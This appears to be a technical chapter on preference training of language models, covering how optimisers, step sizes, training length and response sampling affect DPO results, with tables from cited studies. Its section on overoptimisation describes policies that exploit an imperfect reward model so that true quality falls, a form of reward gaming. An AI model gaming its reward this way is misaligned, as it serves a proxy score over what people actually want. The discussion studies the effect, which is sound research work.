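*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses no loss gradient and searches for small parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Other remedies, such as sharpness-aware minimisation in the optimiser or lower weights on selected rejected tokens, do not change the form of the loss.

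Most of these methods help preferred responses keep more of their probability, but the refusal experiment showed that this can be a poor guide to how the model behaves. If the negative gradient acts as the brake that Wang and colleagues describe, weakening it also has a drawback. For a developer whose pairs contain two near-identical refusals, removing those pairs addresses the cause more directly than any of these changes to the loss.

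## How the optimiser, step size and length of training change the result

In the three-token example, with the same loss and data, a quarter of a step made the preferred token more likely and a full step made it less likely. A real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The gradient gives a direction for each step, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, determines how far each parameter moves and how long earlier gradients continue to affect the updates.

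### From gradients to steps

Each gradient is noisy because it is computed from a batch, a small sample of the training data, and another batch would give a somewhat different direction. The gradient also changes during training. In DPO the pairs stay the same, but the weight on each pair falls as its margin grows. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so the data change with every update.

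The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient $g$ by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the parameters. The other common optimisers add one or two running averages, as *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes.

| Optimiser | What it keeps track of | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Nothing | $-\eta g$ |
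| SGD with momentum | $m \leftarrow \mu m + g$ | $-\eta m$ |
| RMSProp | $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) g^2$ | $-\eta g / (\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon)$ |
| AdamW | $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g$, and $v$ as in RMSProp | $-\eta m / (\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon)$ |

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly past values fade from the averages and are unrelated to the β of DPO. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects for the averages starting at zero and applies weight decay, which at each step moves every parameter slightly towards zero rather than towards the reference model. Weight decay has very little effect in preference training. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it shrinks the parameters by 0.005 per cent over a thousand steps.

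The table compares the rules for a single parameter, with $\mu$ and $\beta_1$ set to the usual 0.9. The first three columns give the typical step size, in multiples of $\eta$, once the averages have settled. The last column gives the number of steps that still go in the old direction after a steady gradient reverses.

| Optimiser | Gradient always 1 | Gradient always 0.01 | Gradient +1 or −1 at random | Steps the old way after a reversal |
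|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| SGD with momentum | 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 6 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AdamW | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 6 |

Momentum increases the effect of a consistent gradient relative to a random one by a factor of about four, because random gradients partly cancel in the average. It also delays the response when the gradient does change direction. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters with small gradients steps of the same size as those with large gradients. This helps when the small gradients carry information, but in RMSProp a parameter whose small gradient is pure noise also takes full-sized steps.

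Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon forms a momentum matrix $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, which has the same patterns at equal strength. If two patterns have strengths of 3 and 0.1, SGD moves the weights 30 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Computing the patterns explicitly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial to the matrix (Newton-Schulz iteration). In its simplest form, each round turns a singular value $s$ into $(3s - s^3)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

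Equalising the patterns stops a few strong ones from dominating the update, but it also amplifies weak patterns that may be mostly noise. Muon applies only to matrices, so AdamW usually updates the remaining parameters. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), the top-ranked language models whose optimiser is public all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and Muon and its variants are more common.

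### How far a run moves from the reference model

The learning rate, the number of steps, the batch size and β together determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. A single preference pair shows how. Suppose that SGD trains on it repeatedly in small steps, and that $\kappa$, the squared length of the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, stays constant. Each step then increases the margin by $\eta \kappa \beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Adding up $n$ steps gives

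$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = \beta^2\, \eta \kappa n$$

The table solves this equation for the margin Δ.

| $\eta\kappa n$ | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.6 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
| 100,000 | 20.3 | 69.0 | 218 |

The margin depends on the learning rate and the number of steps only through their product, so twice the rate for half as many steps leads to the same margin. A low β makes a run start slowly, because the gradient contains a factor of β, but it also lets the margin grow much further before the weight on the pair fades. Of the three values of β, 0.01 therefore gives the smallest margin after a short run and by far the largest after a long one.

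Under RMSProp or AdamW the slow start largely disappears, because dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ cancels any constant factor in the gradient. Lowering β then mainly makes the gradient shrink less as the preference margin grows. The cancellation is also why a learning rate tuned for one optimiser is a poor guide to the right rate for another.

Changing the batch size changes the noise in each gradient and also the effective length of training, because it changes the number of steps in one pass over the data. With 92,000 pairs, a batch of 128 gives about 719 steps and a batch of 64 gives about 1,438. If all steps have the same length, the smaller batch moves the model up to twice as far if successive steps point in similar directions, and about 1.4 times as far if their directions are unrelated.

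Some of the extra distance comes from fitting wrong labels. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a pair's labels are swapped, DPO can keep raising the worse response's probability relative to the reference model without limit. The pair also keeps a high weight for as long as the model disagrees with its label, so a long run keeps pushing the model towards the wrong label.

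### When more training makes answers worse

Researchers first measured the harm from excessive training in the older two-stage procedure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised a policy against this imperfect copy. Past a certain point, optimising the copy's score too far reduced the gold score, an effect known as overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

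$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score rises with distance from the reference model, peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well.

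With weak constraints, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the training data, then got worse. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of a pass is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These runs therefore peaked no more than about 30 steps after warm-up ended.

Larger models were less prone to the decline, as were models trained with IPO, which penalises margins above a fixed target. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss gives no gradient on a pair once βΔ reaches 1, so a stopping point in the loss does not prevent the decline by itself. When β is low, a pair reaches that point only at a large margin, and its margin can still change afterwards as the model trains on other pairs.

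A developer cannot detect the peak from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked the pairs had a discernible relationship with the win rate. The likelihood of preferred responses is only slightly more helpful. Rafailov and colleagues found that as this likelihood fell, the win rate of the summaries again rose and then declined. This supports the view that some likelihood displacement is part of normal improvement, and shows that a long run can produce too much of it.

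A penalty on length did not prevent overoptimisation either, so growing verbosity cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern also appeared with Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset. These models are small by current standards. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so the position of any one peak is uncertain. Every run used the same learning rate, so the curves show the effects of β and training time but not how either interacts with the learning rate.

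More data need not have the same effect on a reward model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from an internet forum, in a single pass. The larger models kept improving at spotting flawed answers and recognising correct ones, but not at predicting subjective preferences. The largest model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. With batches of 10,000, the run took only about 1,500 steps, roughly twice as many as the Pythia runs, so it used a lot of data but fairly few updates. A reward model also generates no text, so it cannot shift probability towards bad answers as a DPO policy can.

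### SGD against AdamW in reinforcement learning

Developers carried AdamW over from pretraining, where SGD performs poorly on language models. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning needs it too. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, with rewards based on checking the answer. The table shows the average score on six tests of mathematics and science, with answers of up to roughly 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

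| Model and answer length | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD matched AdamW on average. On programming tasks with answers of up to 4,000 tokens, its first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher. In a longer run of 500 steps on a set of adaptive puzzles, it scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. Results with PPO were also comparable. Small differences in the table mean little, because two of the six tests each contain only 30 problems from one year of a school mathematics competition, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The tuning was also uneven,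 since SGD's learning rate came from a sweep over five values while AdamW's stayed at 10⁻⁶.

That sweep shows that learning rates are not directly comparable across optimisers. SGD worked best at 0.1 and 1, learned too slowly at 0.01 and collapsed at 10. Its usual rate of 0.1 is 100,000 times AdamW's. However, AdamW divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which brings its effective rate to between 1 and 10 for most parameters, so the two optimisers' steps are more similar than their nominal rates.

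AdamW changes far more of the model's parameters than SGD does. On mathematics, AdamW changed about 9 per cent of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, and SGD changed about 0.01 per cent. For Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles, the shares were 13 and 0.16 per cent. These figures count only parameters that moved by more than 10⁻⁵, so others may have moved by less. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$, which enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. RMSProp, which also divides by $\sqrt{v}$, changed even more parameters than AdamW. SGD also needs less memory, saving 15.7 gigabytes on Qwen3-1.7B.

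Mukherjee and colleagues argue that AdamW's extra machinery should matter less in reinforcement learning because the training problem shifts so quickly that old gradients become misleading. One piece of evidence is the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the accumulated momentum, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. But very noisy gradients would also give a value near zero, even if the underlying direction never changed, and averaging would then be useful. Both values were measured only at step 50, in one run of each kind on Qwen3-1.7B.

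Their argument about $v$ is weaker. The spread of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, and they take this as a sign that individual step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning. But shrinking every gradient by the same factor would also reduce that spread, while making almost no difference to AdamW's updates. The relative variation was still large, with effective learning rates from about 0.1 to 100.

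### Muon after pretraining

In supervised fine-tuning, how well Muon works depends partly on which optimiser was used in pretraining. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Each model then did best when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. On Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, full fine-tuning for mathematics reached 61.7 per cent accuracy with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon, with the learning rate tuned for each. When Qu and colleagues instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, both optimisers reached 59.6 per cent. They conclude that a mismatched optimiser disturbs what the model learned in pretraining, and that limiting the size of the update reduces the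 damage.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a slight advantage for Muon over AdamW. Muon's best validation loss was equal to AdamW's or lower on every dataset, by at most 0.012 nats per token, or about 1 per cent in the probability of a typical token. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its results worsened quickly above that, so a developer who kept AdamW's rate would have found Muon worse. The Muon-trained models also followed general instructions better after training on a specific task. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found the same sensitivity in language and vision models trained from scratch. Muon won every comparison on equal data, but a randomly chosen setting was on average 13.7 per cent worse than the best one for Muon, and 7.5 per cent worse for AdamW.

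*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) best separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the size of its steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to carry out household tasks in a text simulation, with a reward only on completion. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Muon at a high learning rate achieved a success rate late in training that was 11 to 24 percentage points higher than AdamW's at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, depending on the training objective. But Muon's updates to the main weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. When the researchers scaled the updates to the same size, the gain in late success disappeared.

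Tuning AdamW had a similar effect on a larger model with 3 billion parameters, as the table below shows for one of the objectives. The middle column averages success over the whole of training, so faster learning raises this average.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Late success | Average over training | First test at 75 per cent success or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | 0.945 | 0.792 | Step 65 |
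| AdamW, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.940 | 0.853 | Step 40 |
| Muon, 10⁻⁵ | 0.930 | 0.804 | Step 60 |
| Muon, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.936 | 0.856 | Step 30 |

Muon's remaining advantage is its stability with large steps. With another objective and the smallest model, AdamW lost nearly all its success at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, while Muon stayed stable even though its updates were larger. Ruan and colleagues kept the KL penalty fixed and note that tuning it together with the learning rate might change the rate at which AdamW fails.

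### Tests on preference pairs

These comparisons of SGD, AdamW and Muon all use verifiable rewards, task success or supervised text rather than preference pairs. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) provides a more direct test by running DPO on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with the UltraFeedback pairs. It also introduces an optimiser called Soren. Muon makes all singular values of the update equal, whereas Soren passes them through a sigmoid, so the larger ones stay somewhat larger. The average score on six general benchmarks was 57.6 with AdamW, 59.6 with Muon and 61.1 with Soren. Muon added eight minutes to a ten-hour run.

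These benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, so they do not show which model gives answers that people prefer. The comparison also has no score for the model before DPO, so Muon may have taught the model more or damaged it less. There is some reason to suspect the latter. All optimisers chose from the same three learning rates, between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the published algorithm for Muon does not rescale its updates. By Ruan and colleagues' conversion, Muon's updates to a matrix as wide as Mistral's would then be about a thirteenth the size of AdamW's at the same learning rate. A model that changed less during training could easily keep more of its general knowledge.

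Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, measured preferences directly. To counter the squeezing effect, they kept AdamW but changed the point at which it computes the gradient. Their analysis tracks the residual, which is the model's vector of token probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled token and 0 for the rest. The residual shrinks when the model is trained on a preferred token and grows when it is trained against a rejected one, which they treat as ordinary training with a negative learning rate.

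The residual does not grow equally in all directions. Curvature, written $\lambda$, measures how quickly the gradient changes along a direction. For a softmax it is highest where probability moves between tokens that are both likely: two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a curvature of 0.5, and two with 0.01 each give 0.01. In one small step, the part $e$ of the residual along such a direction becomes

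$$e \to \big(1 - s\,(\lambda + r\lambda^2)\big)\, e$$

Here $s$ is proportional to the learning rate and is negative for a rejected token. Plain gradient descent has $r = 0$, so a negative $s$ makes the error grow fastest where curvature is high. This moves probability onto tokens that were already likely.

The term with $r$ comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The coefficient $r$ has the same sign as $\rho$. The next table gives the factor by which one step multiplies the residual.

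| Token and curvature | No SAM, $r = 0$ | $r = 1$ | $r = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred ($s = 0.5$), $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Rejected ($s = -0.5$), $\lambda = 0.4$ | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Rejected ($s = -0.5$), $\lambda = 0.05$ | 1.025 | 1.026 | 1.024 |

A positive $r$ speeds up learning on the preferred token, but only a negative $r$ slows the growth for the rejected one, so the perturbation must have the same sign as the step. Standard DPO code uses one positive learning rate and puts the minus sign for the rejected response inside the loss, so moving uphill on that loss with a positive $\rho$ automatically gives both halves of the update the right sign.

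Ordinary SAM needs two full passes through the model per step, which nearly doubles the training time, and it ran out of memory on Pythia-2.8B in Luo and colleagues' setup. Their version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6 per cent of the parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8 per cent in Mistral-7B. It can compute the perturbation from hidden states the model has already produced, and it adds 2 to 3 per cent to the training time. The theory behind it assumes that those hidden states stay fixed, so it addresses squeezing but not the displacement in single-token answers caused by changes in them.

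The results below are win rates in per cent for the first two models and refusal rates for Gemma.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, against the supervised model | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, against the preferred responses | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, against the supervised model | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, against the preferred responses | 34.8 | 36.6 |
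| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, refusals on training prompts | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, refusals on test prompts | 70.8 | 75.4 |

Logits-SAM also improved results with two other preference losses. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. The benefit depends on the choice of $\rho$. Of the four values that Luo and colleagues report for Pythia, only 10⁻⁴ beat plain DPO in all four comparisons. The main results use a tuned $\rho$ for Logits-SAM but recommended settings for plain DPO, so part of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

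The Gemma experiment repeats the refusal test of Razin and colleagues. The test rates are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, of which the original model would have refused 47, the DPO model 46 and the logits-SAM model 49. Logits-SAM had a larger effect when Luo and colleagues also removed half the pairs according to their CHES scores. The refusal rate on test prompts was 78.5 per cent with this filter alone and 87.7 per cent with logits-SAM added. Plain DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 26 in the original experiment, which used a deliberately high learning rate. If the learning rate explains this difference, lowering it prevented more of the drop in refusals than logits-SAM reversed.

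## Which responses are sampled for comparison

An optimiser can act only on the pairs in the data. To see how much this matters, suppose a prompt has a short list of possible responses and the policy stores a separate logit $\theta_y$ for each one. Judges prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p(y \succ y')$, while the policy's implicit rewards predict a probability of $\hat p(y \succ y')$. When $y$ wins, a DPO step raises its logit in proportion to $1-\hat p$. When $y$ loses, the step lowers the logit in proportion to $\hat p$. Averaged over many judgements, the change is

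$$\theta_y \to \theta_y + \eta\beta \sum_{y'} s(y,y')\,\big[\,p(y \succ y') - \hat p(y \succ y')\,\big]$$

where $s(y,y')$ is the frequency with which the sampler draws the pair. If the sampler never draws $y$, every term is zero and the logit stays where it was, however good the response.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) prove similar theorems, which state that the probability of an unsampled response does not change. This is slightly too strong, because probabilities must sum to one. If three responses are equally likely, and a training step raises the first one's logit by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, the third one's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245, although nobody has judged its quality. In a real network, shared parameters also change the probabilities of unsampled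 responses. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability, again without any judgement of its quality.

Whether training makes a response more or less likely also depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose a good, a middling and a bad response have rewards one unit apart. At the start of training, $\hat p$ is 0.5 for every pair. Judges prefer the middling response to the bad one 73 per cent of the time, so training only on this pair makes the middling response more likely. They prefer it to the good one 27 per cent of the time, so training only on comparisons with the good response makes it less likely.

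### Coverage

Coverage is how far the data include the responses that the trained policy will produce. As runs A and B showed, the loss does not determine how much probability the responses in the data keep. Kim and colleagues prove that any probability these responses lose can go to any other responses while the loss stays at its minimum. A fully trained policy could therefore still mostly produce responses that no judge has seen.

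Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, give a more precise reason to care about particular responses. They define the error on a pair as the true reward gap minus the gap in implicit rewards:

$$\delta(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right]$$

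They then prove that the policy falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective by at most the average of this error, when $y$ comes from the optimal policy and $y'$ from the current one. Errors on responses that neither policy would produce hardly matter. The data should therefore cover good responses, so that training can make them more likely, and the policy's own responses, so that training can correct its mistakes.

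The policy's responses change during training, so a fixed dataset can cover them well at first and badly later, which is one argument for on-policy data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of the responses (on-policy or off-policy) from whether the dataset is fixed or grows during training (offline or online). If a developer samples from the model once and then trains on those fixed responses, the data are on-policy at the first step but become less so as the policy changes. Most of the experiments below still count such data as on-policy.

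### Samplers and the speed of convergence

Shi and colleagues asked how the choice of sampler affects the speed at which DPO reaches the optimal policy. Their analysis uses a table of responses with one logit each, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients, meaning that every step averages over all possible pairs and all possible judgements. They compare three samplers:

- The uniform sampler draws both responses at random, with equal probability for every response in the table.
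- The reward-guided sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which the first response has probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and the second to $e^{-r(y)}$, so the first tends to be good and the second bad.
- The policy-difference-guided sampler works in the same way but replaces the true reward, which nobody knows in practice, with the implicit reward. The first response has probability proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$ and the second to $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)^\beta$.

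All three samplers lead to the same optimal policy in this setting, because each draws every pair of responses some of the time and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They converge at different speeds. After $T$ steps, the error on any pair is at most $0.588^T$ with the uniform sampler, $0.5^{2^T-1}$ with the reward-guided one and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the policy-difference-guided one.

| Steps | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-difference-guided |
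|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.005 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

Convergence is linear when each step multiplies the error by a constant, as with the uniform sampler. It is quadratic when each step roughly squares the error, which doubles the number of correct decimal places.

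The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid. The update contains a gap between two probabilities, $p - \hat p$, whereas the error is a gap between rewards. When the error is small, $p - \hat p$ is about $\sigma'(u)\,\delta$, where $u$ is the true reward gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is 0.250 at $u = 0$ and 0.197 at $u = 1$, so pairs with unequal rewards correct themselves more slowly, and a learning rate that removes one error leaves part of another. The remedy is to draw each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope:

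$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)} = 2 + e^{u} + e^{-u}$$

The uniform pairs supply the constant term 2, and the reward-guided pairs supply the exponential terms. All errors then shrink at the same rate, so a single learning rate can cancel them, leaving only a remainder proportional to the square of the error.

For two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, uniform sampling leaves errors of 0.076, 0.015 and 0.003 after the first three steps. Reward-guided sampling leaves errors of 0.175, 0.007 and 0.00001, so it overshoots at first but is far more accurate by the third step. With only two responses, a better learning rate would make uniform sampling just as fast. Shi and colleagues use rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 to prove that this is not generally possible with three responses. Reward-guided sampling gives a pair with the largest possible reward gap only 27 per cent more weight than a pair of equally good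 responses.

With noisy gradients, both guided samplers reduce the error to a level proportional to the noise, but the policy-difference-guided sampler needs an extra step that rejects some pairs with large implicit gaps. Shi and colleagues give no matching result for uniform sampling under noise. In their simulations, the guided samplers still outperformed uniform sampling, but by less than with exact gradients.

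### From a table to a language model

A language model has far too many possible responses for a table. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so uniform sampling would be useless. Shi and colleagues therefore replace the uniform distribution with one close to the current policy. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from the policy. In the others, the two responses come from the distributions

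$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

each normalised to sum to one. The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second lies halfway between the policy and the reference model. To sample from them, Shi and colleagues use logit mixing, which combines the two models' log-probabilities for every next token. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the first distribution gives them 0.69 and 0.31, while the second gives both 0.5. Because this procedure normalises at every token, it only approximates the intended distribution over whole responses.

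Tests of this method used prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and Iterative-Prompt, a set from earlier work on repeated rounds of DPO. In each of three rounds, the model generated new pairs of responses and a reward model scored them. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after the third round, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
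|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model (ordinary DPO) | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Policy-difference-guided | 80.7 | 84.4 |

The guided sampler beat ordinary DPO by 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points. But plain on-policy sampling achieved most of that gain, and on Iterative-Prompt the remaining 0.9 points are smaller than the variation between runs. In Shi and colleagues' framework, ordinary DPO and on-policy DPO both correspond to the uniform sampler, with different underlying distributions. The convergence theorems therefore can't explain the difference between them, and better coverage is the more likely cause. The evaluation used the same reward model that had labelled the pairs, so it measures how well each method satisfied that model's preferences, not whether people would like the results.

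### On-policy against off-policy data

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early case for on-policy data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compared supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contrastive losses such as DPO, on simplified problems and on full-scale language models. Methods that sampled from the policy or pushed down the likelihood of some responses generally did better than offline training and maximum likelihood. The paper calls both kinds of method mode-seeking, meaning that the methods concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Later experiments, however, found that the benefit of on-policy data varies with the task and the initial model.

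Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, isolated the effect of the task by using DPO throughout and changing only the source of the responses. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from a range of models including GPT-4. The on-policy pairs were the best and worst of several responses from the model being trained. The same reward model labelled both sets. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better with on-policy data in mathematics (by 5.7 percentage points) and coding (by 7.0), but worse in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Averaged over all prompts, the two sources were almost level, at 27.3 per cent for on-policy data and 27.9 for off-policy. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each category is small and the differences of about 3 points could easily be noise. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

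A plausible reason is that in mathematics a model most needs to correct its own mistakes, which appear in its samples. Creative writing has many good answers, and samples from a single model may all be similar, whereas UltraFeedback includes styles the model would seldom produce. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between off-policy data, which can introduce behaviour the model does not yet reliably generate, and on-policy data, which improve behaviour in situations the model already reaches.

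The starting model can matter more than the task. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. They used UltraFeedback as the off-policy data and the same preference model for all labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
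|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been preference-trained, gained more from its own responses than from off-policy data in every round. Phi-2 always did better with off-policy data, though all its scores are so low that the differences mean little. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, needed off-policy data first and then gained 12.5 points from its own responses.

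Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely produces good responses, so it first needs diverse data to learn what judges like. Once it can produce good responses, it benefits more from high-quality data. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from those of on-policy sampling, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points and UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7, so quality alone can't account for the first-round results. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback training added 3.0, while Zephyr's own responses added the most.

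They also propose a test for developers to run before training. A preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the off-policy dataset, and the developer uses on-policy data if the policy wins more than half of the comparisons. Llama-3 initially won 62 per cent, Zephyr 40 per cent and Phi-2 23 per cent. Across these three models plus Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test identified the better data source for 14 of the 15 starting points. The exception was Zephyr after one round of on-policy training, which won 58 per cent of comparisons but improved more with off-policy data. The test also doesn't guarantee a stable run. With a different preference loss, SLiC, using on-policy data after off-policy data cut Llama-3's win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent.

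In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found a similar dependence on the model when they trained on responses from different sources to the UltraFeedback prompts. For the first three sources in the table below, each pair consists of the best and worst of five samples, as scored by a reward model. The scores in the table are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
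|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, labelled by the reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma always preferred | 13.3 | 10.3 |

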